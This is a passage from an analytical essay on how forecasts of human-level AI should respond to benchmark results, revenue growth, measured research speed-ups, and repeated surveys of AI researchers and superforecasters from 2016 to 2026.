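A model can also do well on a test and still fail at the work the test represents. METR built RE-Bench to measure how far AI can automate AI research. A score of 0 matches the starting code, and a score of 1 matches human experts. By the end of 2025 the best score was 1.13, but people still did most of the research. Epoch AI explains that the tasks are unusually "clean", with quick feedback and few things going on at once, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. Anyone who treated a score of 1 as the threshold for automated research would have dated that milestone far too early. The gap between METR's time horizons and the companies' internal figures, which Naam put at more than a hundredfold, supports the same conclusion.

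The trend on such tests may still be informative when the threshold is wrong. Within a year of that RE-Bench score, METR estimated that AI was noticeably speeding up research at one company. If that estimate is right, RE-Bench was a fair early sign that AI would start to help researchers, even though it was a poor measure of when AI would replace them.

### Unknown thresholds, robots and slower growth in compute

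Uncertainty about what score would amount to AGI, which forecasters often cite, is a weaker reason for leaving a date unchanged than it sounds. The earlier example had a spread of 15 years, a correlation of 0.2 and a pass-through of 3. If we add uncertainty about the threshold, unrelated to the near result, until the spread doubles to 30 years, the correlation halves to 0.1 and the pass-through is still 3. A greater spread raises the pass-through only if near results bear on the added uncertainty, as they do on uncertainty about the speed of growth.

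If progress continues at a constant speed, a jump in the score brings every threshold forward by the same amount. So not knowing which threshold corresponds to the milestone justifies leaving the forecast date unchanged only if there may be no such threshold on the scale at all, which is the kind of doubt Erdil raises.

The need for robots does lower the pass-through. HLMI includes physical work, so it requires both software that can do all desk work and robots that can do all physical work. Suppose these have separate, uncertain dates. If the software date moves a year earlier, the expected date for having both moves earlier by about one year times the probability that software would have come last. If that probability is 30%, HLMI moves about 0.3 years earlier. FAOL requires every occupation, so any one measured skill is even less likely to be the last obstacle. This argument largely doesn't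 apply to the expert panel's definition of AGI, which covers only non-physical work. It also largely wouldn't apply to HLMI if AI that did research sped up the development of robots, because the two dates would then move together.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect training compute and the human research workforce to grow more slowly, which would slow AI progress, leaving aside any speedup from automated research. A milestone might then come soon, while compute is still growing quickly, or much later. News from the fast period may still bear on forecasts for the slow one.

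Suppose a milestone needs ten more doublings, and capability doubles twice a year for four years and then once every two years. The first eight doublings take four years and the last two take another four, so the milestone is eight years away. A surprise jump of one doubling removes one of the slow doublings at the end and brings the milestone two years closer, even though a doubling takes only six months at today's speed. If companies merely spent their money earlier than expected, though, the first eight doublings would come sooner but the last two would take as long as before, so ending the fast period six months early would bring the milestone at most six months closer. A forecaster who expects a slowdown therefore needs to know whether a surprise came from better methods or from spending that would have happened anyway.

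### Scores that rise together, and revenue

One argument for a high correlation is that models good at one test tend to be good at others. Epoch AI found that scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, correlate well with scores on coding and machine-learning tests. This may be because the tests all measure the same underlying capability.

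If so, a surprise on several tests at once is stronger evidence than a surprise on one. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.6 with the shared capability and the rest is independent noise. The average of five such scores has a correlation of 0.86 with the capability, because the noise partly cancels. Using 0.86 instead of 0.6 for the first link raises the correlation for the whole path from 0.15 to about 0.21, and the pass-through from 2.25 to 3.2.

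This has two weaknesses. First, scores on any two tests will correlate if both rise over time, but the pass-through rule needs a correlation between surprises. In 2025 every score in Epoch AI's comparison rose, yet Cybench beat its forecast and SWE-bench Verified fell short. Second, the tests may share more than general ability, since they all use short, well-defined tasks with checkable answers, and companies can train for them. Averaging does not remove a bias that every test shares, so even a very broad jump in scores would not resolve Erdil's doubt.

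Revenue is better evidence on that point, because customers pay for work done under ordinary conditions. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized eightfold rate in 2026. Patel's remark implies that revenue should lag behind test scores, but the opposite happened.

Unlike a test score, revenue also has a rough upper limit that we know, which is the world's yearly output. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualized revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025. A thousand times that, about $30 trillion, is around a quarter of world output. Revenue would get there in 3.3 years at eightfold annual growth, in 4.5 years at 4.7-fold and in six years at 3.2-fold. Growth this fast has to slow down or transform the economy within a few years, so a forecaster with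 an HLMI date in the 2040s is betting that it will slow down soon. That is a reasonable bet, since most products that grow this quickly are growing from a small base. Revenue also depends on prices, marketing and how much computing capacity a company has to sell, so it can grow quickly in a year when capability does not.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason for a high pass-through is that AI may speed up its own development. A coding test result would then be evidence about how fast AI will improve as well as how capable it is now.

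In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out in four steps how much research help it takes to speed up progress.

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. To double the overall pace through algorithms alone, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. This matches a world in which algorithms normally supply between half and two thirds of progress.
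2. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up, and about AI's share of it, by widening that range to between 2 and 3.
3. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
4. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months at the higher pace, the required increase is perhaps 10 times.

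Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain but notes that it is close to the roughly 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally. Such reports are poor evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate these gains.

The same steps can be used in reverse, to estimate the pace of progress from researchers' output. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, researchers' total output has more than doubled. Others at METR disagree. On Cotra's assumptions, doubling researchers' output speeds up algorithmic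 progress by a factor of 1.4 and overall progress by only 1.2 to 1.3. This is close to the 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The public figures on code are therefore compatible with a modest speed-up.

The evidence for a larger one comes from METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the combined index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

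That 80% is the least well-supported number in the estimate and the one that matters most for distant dates. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The choice of index matters too. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. Coding and agentic tasks are more relevant to whether AI can speed up research, but they are weaker evidence of whether it can do everything else.

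Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures at face value and estimated the speed-up due to AI at 1.7, which is about what you get by attributing 80% of a doubling to AI (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They could not establish why their model had been so wrong, which is a reason to treat their new 2027 dates with some caution too.

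Google's evidence pointed the other way in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) sets his remark beside figures from the October report. The share of code changes made largely by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

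The two statements can both be true. AI can contribute to every new model without making the whole process measurably faster, because the slowest step sets the pace. Kavukcuoglu's interview also came several weeks after the report. The faster release schedule he referred to, four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, is weak evidence of faster progress, because more frequent releases can look like acceleration even when the trend has not changed. Epoch AI's test for acceleration fills in the gaps between releases for this reason. The October finding deserves more weight than the interview, since Google had looked for an acceleration and had a commercial interest in finding one.

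METR's result still matters despite Google's. A milestone arrives when the first company reaches it, so its date depends most on the fastest company. But Google's experience shows that AI can write most of a company's code without a clear speed-up, so forecasters should not infer faster research from a rise in AI-written code alone.

Even a real speed-up has to keep growing to have a lasting effect. Cotra notes that as ideas become harder to find, AI has to multiply researchers' output by more and more to hold progress at its new pace. If the gain stopped at tenfold, progress would get a one-time jump and then drift back toward its old speed. If the gain kept rising with each new model, forecast dates in the 2040s could move by a decade or more. A second estimate of the speed-up, made a year after the first, is therefore the most useful measurement for a long-range forecaster.

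### Which surprises should move which dates

A famous open problem avoids one weakness of benchmarks, because nobody can train a model on an answer that doesn't exist. Researchers' median date for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, later than their 2047 date for HLMI, yet AI solved one in 2026. Anyone who held both views now has to accept either that HLMI may also come much sooner or that mathematics was easier for machines than it seemed. The second explanation has some merit, since a proof is long and difficult but checkable, like a very hard version of a well-defined benchmark task.

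The table applies these arguments to the milestones defined earlier. It assumes that each surprise is real and came early.

| Surprise | Dates it should move | Dates it should barely move | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single benchmark | The automated coder, if the test is about coding, by weeks or months | AGI, HLMI and FAOL | Training for the test, or the timing of one release, may explain it |
| A broad jump across unlike tests | The automated coder and AGI defined by non-physical work, by about as long as the jump would normally have taken, or longer if growth is about to slow | FAOL, and HLMI if robots are likely to come last | Independent errors cancel, but all the tests may share a bias toward clean tasks |
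| Revenue | AGI defined by economically valuable work, and HLMI by less | The automated coder, which coding results measure more directly | Customers pay for real work, but prices and computing capacity also affect sales |
| A measured research speed-up | All of them, with the most distant moving by the most years if the speed-up lasts | None, unless the speed-up fades, in which case every date moves by the same few months | It changes the speed of growth, and automated research may also bring robots sooner |
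| A famous open problem solved | AI that replaces the best researchers, and AGI definitions that require expert reasoning | FAOL, and the parts of HLMI that need physical skill | It shows long, original reasoning that no company could have trained for directly, in a field where answers are checkable |

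## What repeated surveys of AI researchers show

If researchers come to believe that AI is progressing faster, they should cut their estimates of the time left until near and distant milestones by roughly the same percentage. Surveys can test whether they do, because the same questionnaire covers both kinds of milestone. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers when they expect AI to be able to do single tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor. Another team put similar questions to researchers in 2019. The HLMI date hardly moved from 2016 to 2022, but from 2022 to 2023 it moved much further than the dates for the tasks.

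### New respondents in 2019

The 2016 survey drew 352 responses from authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from autumn 2019 of authors at the 2018 meetings of the same conferences. The researchers contacted 2,652 people, of whom 524 replied and 296 gave usable forecasts. Each respondent predicted when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive and when AI would be able to do three specific tasks.

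The new respondents predicted earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of the 18 tasks in both surveys. Their median date for HLMI was 2060, compared with 2058 in the 2016 survey. The average task went from about 18 years away to 9, while HLMI went from 42 years away to 40. A little over three years passed between the surveys, which explains about a third of the fall for the tasks and more than all of the fall for HLMI.

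The definitions also changed in ways that should have weakened this result. The new respondents in 2019 were asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. This is an easier milestone than HLMI as AI Impacts defines it, but they still gave a later year. The task milestones became harder, because in 2016 a task counted once a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to, while in 2019 it counted only once somebody had done it and made the result public. With constant wording, the contrast between near and distant dates might have been larger.

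But the method of combining answers matters more than the wording. AI Impacts averages the gamma curves it fits to each person's answers. Zhang and colleagues instead take the median of each of the curves' two parameters, shape and scale, separately and draw one curve from the two medians. They chose this method because outliers distort it less and some evidence suggests it gives more accurate forecasts. However, combining one respondent's shape with another's scale can produce a curve that matches nobody's views.

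This seems to have happened with the task of beating professional game testers at all Atari games. In 2016 the typical respondent expected a 50% chance of success within ten years, or by about 2026, whether the question gave probabilities and asked for years or the reverse. Averaging the respondents' curves gives 2025, but using the median parameters gives late 2033. The 2019 survey gave 2024 by the median method, so the forecast appeared to move more than nine years earlier, mostly because the median method's 2016 date was too late.

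The team's supplementary tables repeat the comparison with averaged curves, and most of the movement in the tasks disappears.

| Change from 2016 to 2019 | Median parameters | Averaged curves |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an earlier date | 13 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Median change for a task | 3.5 years earlier | 0.4 years later |
| Putnam Competition, bestselling novel, publishable theorems | 12 to 29 years earlier | 15 to 18.5 years earlier |
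| HLMI | 2058 to 2060 | 2061 to about 2060 |

A change in the questions may also have exaggerated the shift. In 2016, respondents given fixed years estimated the chance that AI could do each task within 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2019 the years were 1, 5 and 10, which could have suggested that the answer lay within a decade. The other format, which gave respondents probabilities and asked for years, stayed the same, and its median answers were earlier for only seven of the 18 tasks.

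The forecast dates for three tasks moved much earlier by either method: matching the best entrants in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates; writing a New York Times bestseller; and proving theorems that a top journal would publish. On the averaged curves, the 2016 respondents dated all three to between 2049 and 2060, not long before HLMI. By 2019 those dates had moved to between 2031 and 2042, while the HLMI date hadn't changed. This is the best evidence in the surveys that the HLMI date is sticky. It also shows that distance alone doesn't make a forecast sticky, since the 2016 respondents expected these tasks to take almost as long as HLMI.

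This is still fairly weak evidence. Each date rests on 27 to 45 answers, and in a survey that small, the three tasks with the latest dates are the most likely to have been placed late partly by chance, so a new group of respondents would tend to give earlier dates. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish the change from chance only for the Putnam Competition, and on only one of two tests. It may also have been reasonable for the HLMI date not to move, since a machine that wins a mathematics contest would still have to learn other work, such as plumbing.

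The 2019 answers also allow a more direct test of whether researchers connect the two kinds of forecast. Someone who thinks AI is progressing quickly should give early dates for both. But Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between respondents' dates for HLMI and their dates for the tasks, with p-values of about 0.7 and 0.8 in two versions of the test. With three tasks per person and wide differences between formats, the data could easily hide a weak correlation, but a strong one should have shown up.

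A lack of correlation between people does not necessarily mean a pass-through of zero, because researchers who start with different HLMI dates might still each respond sensibly to news. Testing this requires asking the same people twice.

### The 49 researchers who answered twice

Zhang and colleagues recontacted everyone who had answered in 2016. Of the 84 who replied, 49 gave HLMI forecasts that the team could match to their earlier ones. They received the 2016 definition, so neither the change in wording nor the change in respondents affects the comparison between their earlier and later forecasts.

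Their median date for HLMI moved from 2062 in the 2016 survey to 2076 in the 2019 survey, and the remaining time rose from about 46 years to 56. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the team does not treat it as significant. The delay also appeared under only one of the two question formats. The 27 people who received fixed probabilities typically put an even chance of HLMI 47 years away in 2016 and 40 years away in 2019, so their date moved about three and a half years earlier. Among the 22 who received fixed years, the typical chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. That fall was significant (p = 0.03), even though the 40-year window ended three years later in the second survey.

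The panel's task forecasts don't show a split between near and distant dates either; if anything, both moved later. By the median method, the dates for 10 of the 18 tasks moved later, although some of those dates come from only one or two people. The answers to the fixed-probability questions also moved later overall (p = 0.04).

The apparent stickiness in 2019 comes from comparing two different groups of people with a method that inflated some of the earlier dates. Too few people answered twice to establish much, but their answers don't suggest that forecasts were sticky.

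### From 2016 to 2022, the tasks slipped too

For the 2022 survey, Grace and colleagues contacted a random half of the previous year's authors at the two conferences, and about 17% took part. Their median date for HLMI was 2060, one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. Small changes to the code and data cleaning had an effect at least as large. Grace and colleagues note in the preprint that these changes moved the 2022 date to 2060 from the 2059 they first reported.

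Most of the other 2016 forecasts had moved later. Of the 18 tasks that the researchers compare with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones. The median for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved from 2138 to 2164. The year with a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2025 to 2029, and the year with a 10% chance of FAOL moved from 2036 to 2050. AI Impacts averages its curves. The count of 13 of 18 tasks that moved earlier by 2019 did not use averaged curves, and on averaged curves most tasks had moved later by 2019 too.

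By the pass-through rule, a forecaster should move a distant date only if the near-term results were surprising. Zhang and colleagues checked whether they were for the 2016 respondents, whose forecasts implied that AI would complete about 3.9 of the listed tasks by the start of 2022, with a plausible range of 1 to 7. The team counted two. The AI Pluribus beat top poker players in July 2019, about two years before the median date, and DeepMind's Agent57 passed the Atari benchmark in March 2020. Both were early, but progress on the list as a whole was not ahead of schedule. The team cautions that language models may already have been able to do several other tasks that no one had tested them on, such as writing a good history essay.

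Given this record, a researcher in 2022 who compared the 2016 forecasts with the results had little reason to forecast HLMI sooner, and perhaps a reason to forecast it later. Keeping the forecast at 2060 looks like a failure to update only to someone who thinks the large improvement in language models after 2019 was a surprise that the task list missed. That view has some merit. OpenAI released ChatGPT within months of the 2022 survey, and researchers changed their answers.

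### From 2022 to 2023, the distant dates moved most

AI Impacts ran the next survey in October 2023, about fourteen months after the last. Forecasts for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved 1.0 year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. The long-range forecasts moved much more in calendar years, with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) expected 13 years earlier and full automation of labor (FAOL) 48 years earlier.

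Remaining time, by contrast, fell by 35% for both HLMI and FAOL. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, HLMI went from 37 years away in 2022 to 24 years away in 2023, and FAOL went from 142 years away to 93. The final column of the table adjusts for the year between the surveys by comparing the new remaining time with what it would have been if the forecast date had stayed the same.

| | 2016 date | 2022 date | 2023 date | Remaining time, 2022 to 2023 | Cut | Cut allowing for the year that passed |
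|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 | 7 to 4 years | 43% | 33% |
| HLMI, median | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 37 to 24 years | 35% | 33% |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 | 28 to 14 years | 50% | 48% |
| FAOL, median | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 142 to 93 years | 35% | 34% |
| Typical task (estimate) | | | | 7 to 5 years | 29% | 17% |

Three of the four cuts for HLMI and FAOL are about a third after subtracting the year that had passed. Faster growth would produce this pattern. Cutting every remaining time by a third means that researchers now expected AI to progress about one and a half times as fast as they had thought in 2022.

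The tasks don't fit this pattern. The estimate in the last row assumes that a typical task was about five years away in 2023. Researchers expected 33 of the 39 tasks within ten years. Fine-tuning a language model without help, which falls near the middle when the tasks are ranked by date, had an even chance by 2028. The forecast for a typical task had moved one year earlier since the 2022 survey, from about 2029 to 2028. Measured from 2023, the remaining time therefore fell from about six years to five, or 17%. The cut would be 25% if the typical task was three years away in 2023 and 11% if it was eight years away. To match the cut for HLMI, the task would have had to be only two years away.

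Applying the 17% to HLMI would have moved its date six years earlier, to about 2054, but researchers moved it 13 years earlier. These two surveys are therefore evidence against the idea that researchers revise near dates and leave distant ones alone, even when revisions are measured as a share of the remaining time. Researchers may instead have moved the distant dates too far.

A third measure is the probability of arrival by a fixed year. In 2022, respondents gave HLMI about a 33% chance of arriving by 2047, estimated from a straight line between the 10% date and the median. In 2023 they gave it 50%. The chance of FAOL by 2116 also rose from about 33% to 50%. These figures are rough because the fitted curves are not straight, but they show that the 48-year shift for FAOL and the 13-year shift for HLMI represent about the same change in opinion. The 2022 curve for FAOL rose by only a third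 of a percentage point a year, against 1.3 points for HLMI, so the same change in probability moved its median almost four times as far. The chance of HLMI by 2029 rose only from 10% to about 14%.

### What changed researchers' minds

The surveys did not ask researchers why their dates had changed, but the differences between tasks give some hints. Grace and colleagues compared the two years' answers to the fixed-probability questions, leaving out the most extreme ones. The expected time until AI could do a task fell most for tasks that involve writing and open-ended questions. It fell by 6.1 years for writing a bestseller and by 5.0 years for answering questions that have no settled answer. For folding laundry it fell by 0.7 years, less than the time between surveys, and it rose slightly for assembling LEGO from instructions and for driving a truck. The largest change for a single named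 occupation was 22 years, for AI researcher.

This is roughly how a careful forecaster should revise their dates after seeing a language model that can discuss almost anything. The 13-year shift in the HLMI date is harder to justify, because HLMI includes physical work, and the dates for laundry, LEGO and trucks hardly moved. Researchers may have judged HLMI directly, from a general impression of how fast the field was moving, rather than from the individual tasks. The missing correlation in the 2019 survey is consistent with that.

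A second possibility is that the tasks understate what researchers learned. AI Impacts kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not AI had already done it, and forecasts for nearly finished tasks have little room to move. Some respondents also seem not to have known how far AI had progressed. Zhang and colleagues counted the Atari task as complete in March 2020, yet respondents in 2023 thought it was still some way off, and slightly further off than respondents had thought in 2022. The wording differs a little between the surveys, but probably not enough to explain a three-year gap.

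A third possibility is that researchers were catching up. Language models may have given them good reason to expect HLMI sooner between 2019 and 2022, but they may not have revised their forecasts until ChatGPT. In that case, the 2022 date was too late, and the 13-year jump in 2023 was a correction that included several years of delayed revision. Overreaction to a famous product would produce the same numbers. Two surveys fourteen months apart are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A median can also stay the same and then jump when every revision is correct, as in the earlier example of two routes to AGI.

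### How far to trust the 13-year shift

The shift might still reflect who answered, since AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 answers from the two original venues with those from the four new ones. The HLMI dates differed by about three months, so the new venues explain almost none of the 13-year shift. The FAOL dates differed by 6.3 years, which is still small compared with the 48-year shift. For the average task, the difference was about a tenth of a year.

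Geography cannot explain the shift either. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Even if none of the 2022 respondents and all of the 2023 respondents had been educated in Asia, the difference would have been less than 13 years. Changes in who chose to reply are harder to rule out, because about five in six people ignored both invitations. The researchers compared respondents with non-respondents and found no strong bias, though people in industry were underrepresented.

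The question format affects the forecasts more than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys does, but each survey split its respondents evenly between the formats, so most of the format effect cancels when comparing years. Even in the fixed-year format, which produces later dates, the 2023 forecast for HLMI was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. In the fixed-probability format, the typical remaining time for HLMI fell by 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4). Because of the format effect, it is very uncertain when researchers expect HLMI, but much less uncertain that they came to expect it sooner.

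AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists some further changes from 2022, including to the order and flow of the questions. These could matter because a different set of preceding questions might contribute substantially to the gap between HLMI and FAOL, which was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The gap has changed by more years between surveys than the HLMI date has.

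The gap is a reason to be cautious about the FAOL figures. Based on testing the questions with researchers and students, Grace and colleagues suggest in the preprint that some people may read FAOL as requiring companies to adopt the machines, although the question says otherwise, or may think of physical work when they imagine an occupation but not when they imagine a task. A shift in the FAOL date could then reflect a change in views about business or robots. The same survey also asked people how far their own area of AI had come toward human level since they joined it. Extending each person's answer at a constant rate gave a third estimate, a median of 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. Human-level performance in separate areas isn't the same as HLMI, but on this evidence the HLMI date fits researchers' experience of their own fields much better than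 the FAOL date does.

The FAOL median also lies beyond the range of many of the answers used to calculate it. Respondents in the fixed-year format gave probabilities for at most 50 years ahead, but the median was 93 years away, so their estimates at that distance were extrapolated from the gamma curve. The HLMI median of 24 years falls within the range of that question's fixed years, which were 10, 20 and 40.

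Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, identifies two steps that require judgment: fitting a continuous curve to each person's three answers, and combining the curves. The Atari example shows that the second step alone can move a date by eight years. This matters less when comparing two surveys analysed by the same method, as AI Impacts did for 2022 and 2023, because a bias that affects both years equally cancels out. But the bias can differ between years. For Atari, the median method gave a far later date than the averaged curves did in the 2016 survey, but only about a year later in the 2019 survey, because the spread of answers had changed.

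The HLMI shift is less exposed to this problem because it also appears in the raw answers to the fixed-probability questions, where people state the year of an even chance themselves, so testing it needs no fitted curve. The same test gives a less clear result for the tasks. Only seven of the 32 changes were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce one or two. Researchers had almost certainly become more optimistic about some tasks, but the average shift of one year is less certain than the 13-year shift for HLMI, and so is any ratio between them.

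### The survey of December 2024

In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which puts the date at 2050. In the December 2024 survey, the median date was about 2054, so the remaining time grew to about 29 or 30 years. Four years is a small change for such an uncertain date, and the two figures may combine the answers in different ways. But the date did not move earlier, even though, as Grace and colleagues note, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad during that period.

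This looks like underreaction, though a silver medal was weak evidence about problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The HLMI date moved much more the year before, which suggests that the same population can revise a distant date a lot one year and hardly at all the next, depending on the question and the news.

Surveys of this size also take a long time to reach the people who use them. In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's (2025) question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the results of the 2024 survey should be out soon. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one and used its HLMI date of 2047 as the experts' current view, though the answers were by then two and a half years old. Researchers may seem slow to react compared with a forecasting platform's latest figure only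 because the survey is old.

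## Superforecasters and repeated expert panels

The AI Impacts surveys mostly compare one year's respondents with another year's. Two Forecasting Research Institute projects follow individual forecasters more closely. In 2022, the institute ran a tournament in which the same people answered near-term and long-range questions, and enough of the near-term questions have now been resolved to show how wrong the participants were. Since 2025 it has also run a monthly panel, and in spring 2026 it asked the panel's members one long-range question for a second time.

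### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, a mix of superforecasters and specialists in risks such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through four stages of forecasting and debate. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* notes that participants stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

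By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had come due. Three were about the best AI scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). A fourth was the question about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to the actual results.

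| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results beat expectations, which would be unlikely if the errors were only noise. But the participants were too optimistic about two climate technologies. The median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, while the actual cost was $7.50. Participants also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. A forecaster who responded to the AI results by becoming more optimistic about every technology would have made the climate forecasts worse.

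The same participants gave AGI by 2030 a probability of 1% (superforecasters) and 9% (experts). The Olympiad result allows a calculation of how far those figures should have moved, because the participants had put a probability on it beforehand. By Bayes' rule,

new P(AGI by 2030) = old P(AGI by 2030) × P(gold by 2025, if AGI arrives by 2030) ÷ P(gold by 2025)

The last term is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Nobody asked either group to estimate the middle term, so the table shows results for several values of it.

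| Chance of gold by 2025, if AGI arrives by 2030 | Superforecasters, from 1% | Experts, from 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 10% |
| 30% | 13% | 31% |
| 60% | 26% | 63% |

A value of 30% is not too high, because a machine that could do almost any intellectual work in 2030 would probably have mastered contest problems for teenagers some years earlier. At 30%, the superforecasters should have raised their probability thirteenfold and the experts about three and a half times, since the result surprised the superforecasters more. These figures are rough because they use the medians of two groups, and no individual necessarily held both views.

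A thirteenfold rise in the probability of an early date may not move the median much. Raising the superforecasters' probability of arrival by 2030 from 1% to 13% shifts 12 percentage points from later years, about 6 of them from after the median. If their probability was spread as thinly around the median as the later panel's, at 2.3 points a year, the median would move about two and a half years earlier.

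Nobody knows how far they actually moved, because the organizers did not survey them again. The closest evidence is from the tournament itself. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports large disagreements and very little convergence over the four months, although participants had a financial reason to persuade each other. This suggests that argument alone did not shift their long-range views much.

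### Short-range accuracy and long-range beliefs

One of the institute's aims was to find out whether people who forecast the next few years accurately also hold distinctive views about the rest of the century. If they did, others could adopt those views. But the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

The missing correlation between people doesn't mean that forecasters can ignore near-term results. As in the 2019 survey of researchers, it doesn't tell us how far each person should respond to news. Suppose all 169 participants had given the Olympiad result a 5% chance. Their accuracy on that question would have been identical, so it could not have correlated with anything, but each of them would still have had the same good reason to reconsider their views on AGI.

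The study also had limited power to find a link. In a sample of 169, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and a score based on 38 questions measures skill imperfectly. If a quarter of the variance in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. Participants also differed little in accuracy from group to group. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a comparison group of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The 38 questions covered bioweapons and hydrogen as well as AI, so someone who understood AI well and carbon capture badly would get a middling score.

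Given this result, someone whose forecasts turned out badly can't yet fix their long-range ones by copying whoever did best in the short run. The experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, which is perhaps a reason to prefer their AGI forecast to the superforecasters' 1%, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all subjects.

Individual participants failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm. This suggests that long-range forecasters need a specific reason to depart from the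 trend in either direction.

### Asking the same people twice

The institute's second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 280 experts had completed at least one survey: 61 computer scientists, 66 economists, 57 people from industry and 96 from policy organizations. The panel also has around a thousand members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, most of whom had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The institute ties part of the pay to accuracy. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90.

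These answers are far more careful than those a conference survey collects. Because the institute knows who gave each answer, it can tell whether results changed because people changed their minds or because different people responded. Murphy and colleagues planned to start repeating questions in the panel's second year, but the first repeat came slightly early, in the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, nine months after the original.

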